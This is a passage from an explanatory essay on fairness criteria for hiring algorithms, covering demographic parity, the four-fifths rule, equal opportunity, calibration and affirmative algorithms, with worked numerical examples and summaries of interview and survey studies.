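Blindness, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness all concern how a program treats a single applicant. Checking them requires, respectively, access to the program, an agreed measure of how similar two people are, and a theory of how a person's life would have gone in another group. A rejected applicant has none of these, only her own file and a rejection email. People who judge a system by its results start instead with how many people in each group applied and how many got through.

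Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Asking about motives is little help in judging a screening system like this. Amazon's models, for example, marked down the word "women's", though as far as anyone knows, nobody there wanted them to.

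Comparing results by group can also reveal a bias that no single decision shows. Suppose again that a firm has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and passes 400 men and 200 women. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 200 more of them would have advanced, but nobody can say which of the 800 rejected women they would have been. Each rejection may come with a plausible reason, such as a short list of skills, so a reviewer reading the files one at a time could approve all 800 rejections without noticing the gap in pass rates.

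The same thing happens with human decision-makers. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) had 1,079 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk act as employers on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. Each participant picked four people from each of three lists of ten, for shopping, event staffing and moving house. In the main version, every list had seven men and three women, so picking at random would yield 1.2 women on average. The researchers paired lists with jobs at random so that differences between candidates wouldn't favour any one job. Participants picked an average of 1.24 women for event staffing, 1.23 for shopping and 1.06 for moving. Yet 59% of all participants said they had not considered gender when choosing movers. Many of them may have been right. One person's four picks can't show whether gender influenced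 them, and only the averages show that women were at a disadvantage for moving compared with the other two jobs.

### Equal selection rates

The simplest test of results is *demographic parity*, which requires equal selection rates for all groups. Let *Ŷ* = 1 mean that the system passes an applicant to the next stage, and let *G* be the applicant's group. For two groups, A and B, the condition is

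$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B).$$

The left side is group A's selection rate and the right side is group B's. Chance alone will usually keep the two from matching exactly, so a practical test needs some slack. The best-known version is the *four-fifths rule*, from hiring guidelines of the EEOC (2024) that date from 1978. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, US agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disadvantage that the employer has to justify. A process passes if

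$$\frac{\text{lowest group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}} \ge 0.8.$$

The rule uses a ratio because, as Fabris and colleagues point out, a difference in pass rates can hide a large disparity when few people pass. If a company passes 2% of men and 0.5% of women, the rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, but a man is four times as likely to advance.

The 80% line is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions on both sides of it. If five people from each group apply, and three from A and two from B are selected, the ratio is 0.67. This is below the line but means very little, because one more selection from B would make the rates equal. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, above the line. The gap is still 500 people, far too many to be chance, and regulators may count it as adverse impact if it also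 matters in practice. They may also disregard a large gap if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual set of applicants from one group.

Demographic parity has a more serious weakness: it ignores which members of each group are chosen. Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each for 60 interview places, and 60 people in A and 30 in B are qualified. A firm could carefully choose 30 qualified people from A and pick 30 people from B at random. Both selection rates are 30%, so the firm satisfies demographic parity, but only about nine of its 30 picks from B can do the job. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) point out that when a company hires this way, the people it hires from B perform worse, and their record then counts against later applicants from B. This can happen unintentionally if the company has hired mostly from A in the past and so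 is better at judging people from A.

### Equal chances for the qualified

*Equal opportunity* avoids this problem by comparing only the qualified. If *Y* = 1 means that an applicant is qualified, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

The firm that drew names from a hat fails this test, because it picked 30 of the 60 qualified people in A (50%) and about 9 of the 30 in B (30%).

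Now suppose the firm can tell who is qualified and interviews only those applicants. It has 90 qualified applicants for 60 places, so it must turn away 30 people who could do the job. Which 30 it should turn away depends on the criterion.

| Rule | Picked from A | Picked from B | Ratio of selection rates | Share of A's qualified picked | Share of B's qualified picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 67% | 67% |
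| Just passing four-fifths | 33 | 27 | 0.82 | 55% | 90% |
| Demographic parity | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 50% | 100% |

Equal opportunity gives every qualified applicant the same two-in-three chance of an interview, but the selection rates are then 40% for A and 20% for B, a ratio of 0.5 when the four-fifths rule requires at least 0.8. To pass, the firm has to move seven interviews from A to B, because moving six leaves 34 and 26, a ratio of 0.76. Under demographic parity, every qualified person in B gets an interview, but only half of those in A do.

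The firm can arrive at 40 and 20 without knowing anyone's group. If it draws 60 of the 90 qualified names from a hat, each person has a two-in-three chance of being picked, so on average 40 places go to A and 20 to B. The split will vary by a few places, but B gets the 27 it needs to meet the four-fifths rule in fewer than one draw in a thousand. A procedure that ignores group and never picks an unqualified person would therefore fail the rule almost every time.

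When everyone selected is qualified, a group's selection rate equals its base rate multiplied by the share of its qualified members who are selected. For A this is 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4, and for B it is 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.2. If that share is the same in both groups, the ratio of selection rates equals the ratio of base rates, 30 to 60. A failed four-fifths test can therefore mean that the firm treated B's qualified applicants worse, or only that it counted a smaller share of B's applicants as qualified.

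### When "qualified" is the unfair part

The counts of 60 and 30 depend on how the firm measures "qualified". If that measure is harsher on B, a system that satisfies equal opportunity will be harsher on B's applicants too, while appearing to treat them equally. Managers' ratings can be harsher on B, and so can length of service if harassment drives B's members out early. Fabris and colleagues add previous experience in the same line of work. Employers give it a lot of weight, and a group they once kept out of an occupation now looks inexperienced.

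Suppose that 60 people in B could do the job, but the measure counts only 30 of them as qualified. The firm still picks 40 people from A and 20 from B, and its records still show that it picked two thirds of the qualified people in each group, just as they would if the measure were accurate. But it has picked two thirds of the capable people in A and only one third of those in B. The split of 30 and 30, which looked like favouritism towards B, would have given capable people in both groups the same 50% chance.

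The true number of capable people in B may lie in between. The next table shows, for different values of that number, how to divide the 60 places so that capable people in both groups have equal chances.

| Really capable in B | Fair split between A and B | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 and 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 36 and 24 | 0.67 |
| 48 | about 33 and 27 | about 0.8 |
| 60 | 30 and 30 | 1.00 |

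The four-fifths rule is thus consistent with equal opportunity in this pool only if the firm's measure has missed at least 18 capable people in B. The firm could check this, for instance by interviewing some of the people it rejected based on that measure, but most firms don't.

Some supporters of demographic parity would defend it even if the measure of ability were accurate. They may accept that only 30 people in B can do the job today, perhaps because B's schools were worse, and argue that both groups still have an equal claim to the places. This is a moral claim, so better measurement can't settle it. In this pool, equal rates would deny interviews to ten qualified people in A who would have had one under a split of 40 and 20. The claim is much easier to defend when, as here, everyone picked can do the work than when equal rates require the firm to take people who can't.

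A compromise is to compare selection rates only among applicants who are alike in some respect, such as education. Researchers call this conditional demographic parity, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, uses it alongside ordinary demographic parity. The result depends on what the tester holds constant. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an employer who demands more education than the job needs in order to keep a group out. Selection rates may be equal among applicants with that level of education, so the test would miss the discrimination in the requirement itself.

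Equal opportunity has the same weakness when "qualified" is badly defined. Barocas and colleagues accept this, but point out that training a model to predict a bad target is no better. They add that if people can't agree on an adequate target, the right response may be to stop using such a model. They also see a practical benefit in publishing error rates for each group, because an employer that has to report missing more of B's qualified applicants has a reason to collect better data on B.

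### How people who hire judge these criteria

In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) asked 17 professionals working in the Netherlands to judge five fairness criteria. The participants included HR managers, recruiters, diversity officers, a chief executive and a work psychologist. The interviews took place between May and July 2022 and lasted 75 minutes on average. Sarkar and Liem explained each criterion in plain words and pictures, using the example of a job that had mostly gone to men. They never mentioned algorithms, because people may judge the same decision differently if a machine makes it. Participants rated each criterion from 1 to 5 for how well they understood it, how fair it was and how much it would improve gender diversity. They also discussed whether it would work in practice, and rated fairness again at the end.

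One of the five was calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of being qualified in every group.

| Criterion | Understanding | Fairness | Help for gender diversity | Main practical worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone understood it | Most argued that it was unfair; final ratings were spread across the scale | More doubted it than believed in it | A minority among applicants stays a minority |
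| Equal opportunity | Everyone understood it | Most gave it 1 or 2; slightly milder at the end | Many were certain it would not help | It relies on an earlier committee's choices |
| Calibration | Most found it confusing | Most gave it 3 or less | Most gave it 3 or less | Nobody could see where the scores came from |
| Individual fairness | Everyone gave it 4 or 5 | Most gave it 4 or 5; slightly lower at the end | Opinion was divided | Two applicants are never really alike |
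| Counterfactual fairness | Most understood it well | Mostly positive; slightly lower at the end | Most were unsure | Whether gender should be part of the selection at all |

Seventeen people are too few for statistical conclusions, and Sarkar and Liem draw none. The participants' reasons are more informative than their ratings, because people often gave the same low rating for opposite reasons. In the demographic parity example, 70 men and 30 women applied and the firm passed 30% of each group. A diversity officer and an inclusion specialist wanted more for women than equal rates provide. The officer called the rule "fair in theory, unfair in result", and the specialist felt it was "really wrong" that only nine women went through. A recruitment consultant objected to considering gender at all, saying "I want to select the best candidates."

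Many participants liked equal opportunity least, but they were rejecting a particular version of it. Firms had told Sarkar and Liem that they couldn't track what happened to rejected applicants, so the example counted people as "qualified" if a previous selection committee had chosen them. Participants didn't trust that committee. "You're copying the same bias", said a recruiter with 23 years' experience. Several said they would need to know why the committee had decided as it did. This is the objection about unfair measurement, and these professionals raised it without any mention of software. Their answers give little evidence of whether they would object to equal chances for people who really are qualified.

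Participants were similarly suspicious of scores. An HR manager said of calibration that "it's just a number and you don't know what it's based on". The two criteria that compare individuals were more popular, though few participants thought them practical. The recruiter who distrusted the committee said of individual fairness, "It's the most fair thing to do, but it doesn't make any sense." An assistant professor who hires staff questioned what it could mean for two candidates to be alike. In the professor's example, a man and a woman finished their doctorates in the same year and have published 16 papers each, but the woman has been more productive because she has taken maternity leave twice in that time.

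The same recruiter liked counterfactual fairness, "especially if you test it". Participants saw a simple version, in which changing an applicant's gender should not change the decision. This is closer to swapping the name on a résumé than to the full definition, so the favourable ratings are mainly evidence of support for the simple swap. The assistant professor saw a difficulty even with the swap, because a man's CV can't contain a pregnancy.

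Other interviews suggest that equal opportunity is more popular when people trust the word "qualified". For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five representatives of client companies. Most started from qualifications and said that nothing else should matter among qualified people. When asked how to check a list of 20 recommended candidates who were all qualified, several wanted to compare it with the wider pool. One participant reasoned that if five of 25 qualified people are women, about one in five of the people the recruiter contacts should be a woman. In the pool of 200, this reasoning gives B a third of the interviews, or 20 places, as equal opportunity does. Only one of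 the 40 fully supported equal quotas. Another thought quotas might be necessary in some fields, and two warned that strict quotas would create new unfairness.

The interviews are also relevant to the case for counting results by group. Some interviewees explained away a list with only men at the top by saying the men were probably better qualified, and none of the recruiters considered whether they would notice on their own that a list was too skewed.

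People's judgements of fairness also depend on what they know about the groups. Participants in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) consistently preferred models that treated groups identically when they heard that the groups performed equally or heard nothing about performance. Learning that performance differed strongly influenced their judgements, and they no longer always considered strict equality the fairest option. A survey that asks about equal selection rates without mentioning base rates may therefore find more support for demographic parity than it would if respondents knew those rates.

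Sühr and colleagues asked the stand-in employers in the TaskRabbit experiment to describe how they had made their choices, then read a random sample of 100 answers at least 200 characters long. They report that 12.4% of these participants said they had actively tried to enforce gender parity, and that 35% expressed a preference for treating similar people alike without regard to gender. (The first figure can't come from exactly 100 people, so the base must have been slightly different.) Nobody had asked them about fairness, so the answers show that both principles occur to people unprompted, and treating similar people alike came up almost three times as often. The figures are a poor guide to how many people support each principle, because they count only those who raised the subject themselves, and people who write long answers may care more about it than others.

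Some participants knowingly favoured one gender for one task and then "made up for it" in another to balance the groups overall. The totals across all three tasks might show perfect parity, but a woman who wanted the moving job would still have lost it because she was a woman. Results therefore need to be checked for each job as well as in total.

### Equal results and unequal treatment

Many of these people worry that equalising results for groups means treating individuals unequally, and the pool of 200 supports them. Under demographic parity, a qualified person in A has a 50% chance of an interview, while a qualified person in B is certain of one. If the firm only wants to pass the four-fifths rule, the chances are 55% and 90%. Seven qualified people in A lose their places to seven qualified people in B, and the firm can't justify this by a difference in ability. Group A's good average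 result doesn't address the complaint of anyone among the seven who wants to be judged as an individual.

The US Justice Department made a legal version of this objection in June 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel argued that the EEOC's guidelines make employers liable for effects alone and so "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The EEOC has since moved to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The pressure is real whether or not the legal argument is right, because moving seven places is quick and cheap, and an employer who fears an investigation may prefer it to a long study of whether its test is any good.

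But the objection is much weaker when equal rates are used as a warning rather than a target. Under the guidelines, an employer that fails the four-fifths rule can defend its procedure by showing that it predicts or represents important parts of the work. In the pool of 200, a firm with sound evidence that its measure is right could keep its split of 40 and 20. Burrows defends the approach as a way to find out whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. An HR adviser in Sarkar and Liem's study drew the same distinction when she called equal selection rates "something to monitor but not to aim for". When a firm compares groups only to learn where to check its procedure, the comparison takes nothing from anyone in A.

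The comparison can also lead to a better result for B without unequal treatment. Suppose the firm finds a second test that is just as good at identifying qualified people but yields 35 interviews for A and 25 for B. The guidelines tell employers to prefer the procedure with the smaller adverse impact when two are about equally valid. If the firm switches, every applicant takes the same test and faces the same pass mark. A strict critic could correctly object that the firm considered group results when choosing the test, but nobody in A had a right to the first test, and the firm has no job-related reason to prefer it.

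The objection is weaker against equal opportunity than against demographic parity, because equal opportunity gives qualified people in both groups the same chance, but it can still apply. Suppose the firm's test is worse at recognising ability in B, so that 45 of the 60 qualified people in A (75%) reach a single pass mark, but only 15 of the 30 in B (50%) do. To bring both shares to two thirds with the same test, the firm would have to raise the pass mark for A and lower it for B. Barocas and colleagues note that people commonly object to such separate thresholds. Someone in A could then lose out to someone in B with a lower score. Whether this wrongs the person in A depends on what the scores mean, because if the test understates the ability of people in B, the candidate with the lower score may be the better one.

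## The case for using demographic attributes

One argument for letting a screening program use sex, race or age is that it may make the program more accurate. If a test understates the ability of people in one group, an employer can correct their scores only by knowing who belongs to that group. Another argument is that employers shut some groups out for generations, and a fair system should do something to make up for it. These arguments often appear together, but they can conflict. When a group's scores are correct but low because of past exclusion, redress is a reason to favour the group, but accuracy is not.

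### What a career gap means

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to a firm with similar résumés, all of which include a two-year career gap. Most of the women stopped work to look after children, and most of the men lost a job and had trouble finding another. The firm's records show that 70% of such women and 40% of such men are qualified. The firm interviews anyone with at least a 60% chance of being qualified.

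A blind program can't distinguish between the two kinds of gap, so it gives all 400 applicants the average chance of being qualified, 55%. The firm interviews none of them and turns away 140 qualified women. A program that also uses sex gives the women 70% and the men 40%, and all 200 women get an interview. The men are no worse off, because the blind program rejected them too. If the firm can't hold extra interviews, the women replace other applicants who were less likely to be qualified.

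Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that blinding algorithms to race is a misleading route to fairness and may do harm. They say a firm should first make the most accurate predictions it can from all its data, including demographic attributes. If it also cares about equity, it can then apply the predictions differently, for example by setting a lower pass mark for one group. A firm that wants to hire 50 women will find the best 50 only if its program ranks women accurately, and hiding information makes the ranking less accurate. In an example from college admissions, they found that including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

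In medicine, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated the risk of diabetes from a health survey of about 18,000 American adults. It assumed that the benefits of screening outweigh the drawbacks for anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%. A model using only age and body mass index estimated a 1.15% risk for some Asian patients, but close to 2% of such patients had diabetes. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have gone unscreened even though they could expect to benefit. The model also overestimated the risk for white patients and would have screened about 9% of them even though the expected drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Adding race and ethnicity to the model removed these systematic errors.

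This is good evidence that ignoring demographic attributes can make predictions worse for every group, but the benefits of using them only partly carry over to hiring. A more accurate score helps a patient even when it lowers her score, because she avoids a pointless test, whereas an applicant whose score is lowered loses the interview.

The program also needs enough data to learn what a résumé line means for each group. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, quote an example from Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth about the SAT, an American college entrance test. In their example, majority students hire tutors, take the test several times and report their best score, while minority students don't. The same score therefore means different things in the two groups, and a blind model will mostly fit the majority, which is larger. Adding the attribute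 lets a model learn the difference if it has data on thousands of students. It would do little for the firm with 20 disabled people among its 1,000 past employees, because 20 cases are too few to learn what a career gap means for a disabled applicant.

### When better information shuts a group out

Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when an employer treats groups differently because of what group membership predicts, rather than out of dislike. Patty and Penn give an example in which it excludes every woman. Half of each sex are qualified and half pass a test, but the test is less informative about women: 80% of the men who pass are qualified, compared with 60% of the women. The firm loses twice as much on an unqualified hire as it gains on a qualified one, so it hires only people who are at least two-thirds likely to be qualified. It therefore rejects even the women who pass.

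Now suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the firm can't see their sex. Anyone who passes has a 70% chance of being qualified, which is good enough, so the firm hires everyone who passes. The table counts a qualified hire as a gain of one and an unqualified hire as a loss of two.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Qualified people hired | Firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can't see sex | 500 | 500 | 700 | 100 |
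| Firm can see sex | 500 | 0 | 400 | 200 |

When the firm uses sex, its gain doubles, but 300 qualified women miss out on jobs. The firm is reasoning as it did about career gaps, but here the extra information lowers its estimates for women instead of raising them. The prediction argument therefore shows that using an attribute can improve accuracy, but whether this helps the disadvantaged group depends on whether the blind estimates for that group were too low or too high. Kleinberg and colleagues could reply that a firm that cares about equity can lower the pass mark for women. But a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to do so, and it now has the information it needs to exclude them. A test that worked equally well for women would solve the problem without requiring the firm to lower the pass mark.

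In this example the women's qualifications are fixed. In other models, which follow the economist Kenneth Arrow, people decide whether to become qualified, so an employer's low expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a course costs £2,000 and the job is worth £10,000 to an applicant. Applicants who have taken the course pass the firm's test 80% of the time, and those who haven't pass 20% of the time. If the firm hires everyone who passes, taking the course raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 60 percentage points. That increase is worth £6,000, which is more than the course costs.

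But suppose the firm believes that women don't take the course, and treats a woman's pass as luck. Women then gain nothing by taking the course, so none do, and the firm's belief is correct. Men of the same ability keep training, because the firm trusts their results. Patty and Penn credit the best-known analysis of this kind to Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, who showed in 1993 that this can happen even when the groups start out identical.

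This is a serious objection to relying on accuracy alone. A program trained on the firm's records would correctly predict that women are seldom qualified, and no check against those records would reveal that the firm's own behaviour had caused the shortage of qualified women. If the firm couldn't see applicants' sex, it would have to treat every pass alike, and training would be worth as much to women as to men. The models are simplified, though, and Patty and Penn point out that the models don't explain why employers and applicants settle on a belief about one group and not the other. They show that the trap is possible but don't measure how common it is.

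### Accurate about what?

The examples so far assume that the firm's records show who is qualified. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that this assumption is usually false, and that much of the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy depends on it. A change that makes a program fairer and better at finding good employees can still lower its accuracy as measured against those records, as with the even-handed model that came last when judged by a firm's hiring record.

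The objection also applies to the career-gap argument. The same firm's recruiters had hired 80% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women. If its program could not infer sex from the résumés, adding sex would change its estimate of a qualified applicant's chance of being hired from 60% to 80% for men and 40% for women. The program would then predict the recruiters' decisions better but treat women worse. Adding an attribute improves a program's judgement of people only if the outcome the program predicts is a fair measure of them.

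Cofone adds that even for a fixed target there is seldom one best model. Research by Emily Black and colleagues indicates that developers can almost always find several models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes about different groups. A firm that looks for these alternatives, rather than stopping at the first model that works well, may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy.

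Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that some definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups, can't conflict with accuracy because they are themselves about accuracy. A firm can equalise error rates by making more mistakes about the group it used to judge well. In the diabetes study, screening everyone with a risk above 1.5% would miss 1.7% of white diabetics and fewer than 0.1% of Asian ones. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that doctors could bring both figures to 0.7% by screening white patients from a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only from 2.5%. But doctors would then be testing white patients who don't need it and missing Asian patients who do.

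So the conflict is real in at least some settings. Laboratories can detect diabetes, so the argument about biased targets is weak there. It is much stronger in hiring, where the target is often an earlier recruiter's opinion. Cofone denies only that there is a general trade-off, and proposes a test for identifying when one may arise.

### Calibration, and why the criteria conflict

The blind career-gap program gave everyone 55%, but that score meant a 70% chance for a woman and a 40% chance for a man. It therefore lacked *calibration*, the requirement that a score mean the same chance in every group. With *S* for the score, and *Y* = 1 for a qualified applicant and *G* for the group as before, the condition is

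$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

A recruiter has a practical reason to want a score of 70 to mean the same thing for men and women. Otherwise, the recruiter has to look up each applicant's sex to interpret the score correctly.

A program's scores can be calibrated even if it doesn't assess anyone individually. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and a program gives everyone in A a score of 60 and everyone in B a score of 30. These scores are perfectly calibrated. But if the pass mark is 50, everyone in A passes and everyone in B fails, including the 30% of B who could do the job. People who want to be judged as individuals would rightly object, so calibration can be only part of what they want from a score.

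When a program only passes or rejects people, the corresponding condition for those who pass is equal *precision*. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. If it is 80% for both groups, a recruiter has no reason to trust a pass less for one group than for the other. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when the groups' base rates differ, a program generally cannot combine equal precision with both equal chances for the qualified (equal opportunity) and equal chances for the unqualified.

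The identity follows from counting people. Take *n* applicants from one group, of whom a share *p* are qualified, and suppose the firm selects a share *t* of the qualified. It has then selected *tpn* qualified people. If precision is *v*, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified people among those selected for every qualified one. At 80% precision, for instance, that is one for every four. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people selected, and dividing by all the unqualified applicants, (1 − *p*)*n*, gives the share of them who get through:

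$$u = t \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v}.$$

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, *u* must differ. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with base rates of 60% in A and 30% in B, and the firm selects two thirds of the qualified people in each group with a precision of 80%. From A it selects 40 qualified people and 10 of the 40 unqualified people, or 25%. From B it selects 20 qualified people and 5 of the 70 unqualified people, or about 7%. An unqualified applicant from A is therefore three and a half times as likely to be selected as one from B. The firm also rejects 10 qualified people from B while selecting 10 unqualified people from A.

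The firm can equalise the chances of the unqualified only by giving up one of the other conditions.

| Condition the firm gives up | Qualified selected, A and B | Unqualified selected, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for the unqualified | 40 of 60 and 20 of 30 (67% each) | 10 of 40 (25%) and 5 of 70 (7%) | 80% and 80% |
| Equal precision | 40 of 60 and 20 of 30 (67% each) | 4 of 40 and 7 of 70 (10% each) | 91% and 74% |
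| Equal chances for the qualified | 16 of 60 (27%) and 28 of 30 (93%) | 4 of 40 and 7 of 70 (10% each) | 80% and 80% |

In the second row, a manager who tracks results will notice that a pass from B is less reliable than a pass from A, and may start to discount passes from B. In the third row, a qualified person in A is little more than a quarter as likely to be selected as a qualified person in B. Patty and Penn note that people in different positions will care about different columns. A qualified applicant wants a high chance of selection, and an employer wants high precision.

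The identity holds however the firm chooses people, so the firm cannot avoid the conflict by adding or removing the attribute. Human recruiters face the same conflict. It disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the firm never selects an unqualified person, because *v* is then 1 and *u* is zero for both groups. A similar theorem by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan has the same kind of exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Neither is likely in a large recruitment round.

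These results became well known through an argument about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white ones, although a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Because the measured rates of reoffending differed, no program that made mistakes could have met both standards.

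How much this matters depends on the gap between the base rates. If they were 60% in A and 55% in B, with the same precision and the same chance of selection for qualified people, the firm would select 25% of unqualified people in A and 20% in B. Many people would accept that difference. If the firm's measure of "qualified" overlooks capable people in B, the conflict may come from the measure rather than from a real difference between the groups.

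### Making up for past exclusion

Suppose a trade refused women for decades and has now stopped. Among its applicants with ten years' experience, 80 are men and 20 are women, and experience makes people better at the work. A program that selects accurately on experience will pick about four men for every woman. Those it picks gain further experience and the others don't, so the next firm to advertise a job will see a similar mix of applicants. The men still benefit from a time when they had half as many people to compete with, even though the scores are right and nobody involved needs to be prejudiced.

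On the redress view, a neutral system in this situation preserves the results of the old exclusion, and a fair one should favour the people the trade excluded. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) summarises several proposals for such *affirmative algorithms*. One would lower the risk scores of defendants from over-policed groups. Another would direct housing loans to people harmed by discriminatory housing policies. A third example, a cancer model that uses demographic variables to adjust for past underdiagnosis, fits the prediction argument better, because its purpose is to estimate the patient's risk accurately.

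Critics object that preferring women burdens and benefits the wrong people. A man of 25 who loses an interview never kept a woman out of anything, and the woman who gets it may have had every advantage. A defender can answer that nobody is blaming him, and that he is losing an advantage he would not have had in a trade open to everyone. This answer is persuasive when the two applicants are about equally good, but less so when he is clearly better at the job, since part of his lead may come from his own work. A program that used evidence of actual disadvantage would choose its beneficiaries better than one that used sex alone, though such evidence is harder to collect.

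An employer who accepts the argument still has to decide how much to favour a group, and accurate predictions can help it assess the tradeoff. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that pays for rides to court so that people don't miss their hearings. Black residents lived further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to get as many people to court as possible produced 730 extra appearances and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides produced 710. The researchers don't call either choice correct. An employer could use the same method to estimate how much expected performance it would lose by favouring a group to a given degree, provided its measure of performance was sound.

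### What people think of affirmative algorithms

Lima and colleagues tested opinion about redress in an experiment with 598 US residents, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone read about a program trained on several companies' past hiring decisions. It scores applicants on their résumés and cover letters and recommends whom to interview. Each participant then saw one of four versions:

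- The *affirmative* program was more likely to recommend people from historically marginalised groups than others with similar qualifications.
- The *discriminatory* program was more likely to recommend people from historically privileged groups.
- The *fair* program was equally likely to recommend people with similar qualifications, whatever their group.
- The control version gave no information about how the program treated groups.

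Participants rated the program's fairness and objectivity, their trust in it and their support for its use, each on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average difference, in points, from the control version. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Program | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | +0.67 | +0.44* | +0.41* | +0.59 |
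| Affirmative | −0.55 | −0.23* | −0.66 | −0.34* |
| Discriminatory | −1.44 | −1.24 | −1.51 | −1.43 |

The affirmative program scored between the other two on every measure. On average, participants thought it less fair than a program whose treatment of groups they knew nothing about. But they rated the discriminatory program about a point lower still, so most of them can't have thought that favouring either side is equally bad.

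Participants preferred the "fair" program, which was described only as treating people with similar qualifications equally. They did not compare this notion of fairness with equal selection rates, equal opportunity or calibration, and Lima and colleagues accept that other notions might have received different support. Participants were also not told that the program was blind to demographic attributes. A program that used sex to interpret a career gap correctly could fit the description, so the result is not evidence against the prediction argument. The description also left open what "similar qualifications" means, which is the point at issue in the redress argument when one group had less chance to acquire them.

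Participants read that the affirmative program "was found to be prioritizing" marginalised groups, which sounds more like a fault someone discovered than a policy someone chose and defended. The program favoured people only over others with similar qualifications, so the ratings don't show what participants would think of one that preferred a less qualified applicant.

Politics explains part of the disagreement about the affirmative program. Lima and colleagues report that liberals rated it as positively as the fair program, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the discriminatory one, but their statistics support a somewhat weaker contrast. The more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative program, but there was no clear trend in how fair or objective they thought it. The trend across political views also did not differ significantly between the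 affirmative and fair programs.

The political split is clearest in the gap between support for the affirmative program and support for the discriminatory one. This gap grew by about 0.55 points with each step towards the liberal end of a five-point political scale. A rough calculation from the average gap suggests that the most conservative participants supported the two programs about equally, while the most liberal preferred the affirmative one by about two points. Ratings of the fair program didn't vary with politics, and people across the spectrum rated the discriminatory program poorly, liberals most of all. Participants' race and gender made no significant difference to how they compared the four hiring programs.

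Participants' race did affect ratings in a parallel experiment about bail, where white participants rated the affirmative program lower than others did. Politics had no significant effect on how the 595 participants compared the programs. Opinion about redress therefore seems to depend on the setting, and the hiring results can't be assumed to hold for affirmative algorithms in general.

Some participants first read two paragraphs about past injustice, describing companies that refused candidates from marginalised groups, but their ratings were no different from anyone else's. In the hiring experiment, the researchers recruited these readers a week after the others, which weakens the comparison. In the bail experiment, they recruited everyone at the same time and found the same result.

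Lima and colleagues think that people disagree about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagree about who is marginalised. The descriptions named no groups, so participants had to supply their own. When asked which groups came to mind, 82% of people across the two experiments mentioned racial minorities, 23% mentioned women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. In the hiring experiment, liberals were more likely to mention each of these groups, and men were less likely to mention gender or LGBTQ+ people.

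This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Politics predicted both which groups people named and how they rated the program, and the researchers did not test whether the groups people named explain their ratings. Someone thinking of race was, in effect, rating a different program from someone thinking of poverty. A developer has to list the groups that the program will favour, which is difficult when two people who both support redress may want different lists.

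## Does removing the attribute stop the discrimination?

A developer who leaves sex and race out of a screening program doesn't have to decide which groups to favour. Defenders of this approach also expect it to end most of the discrimination, while critics expect the program to keep discriminating through proxies such as career gaps. Researchers can test this by measuring how much a résumé reveals about an applicant's sex and race after the name is removed, and whether programs still treat applicants differently on those grounds.

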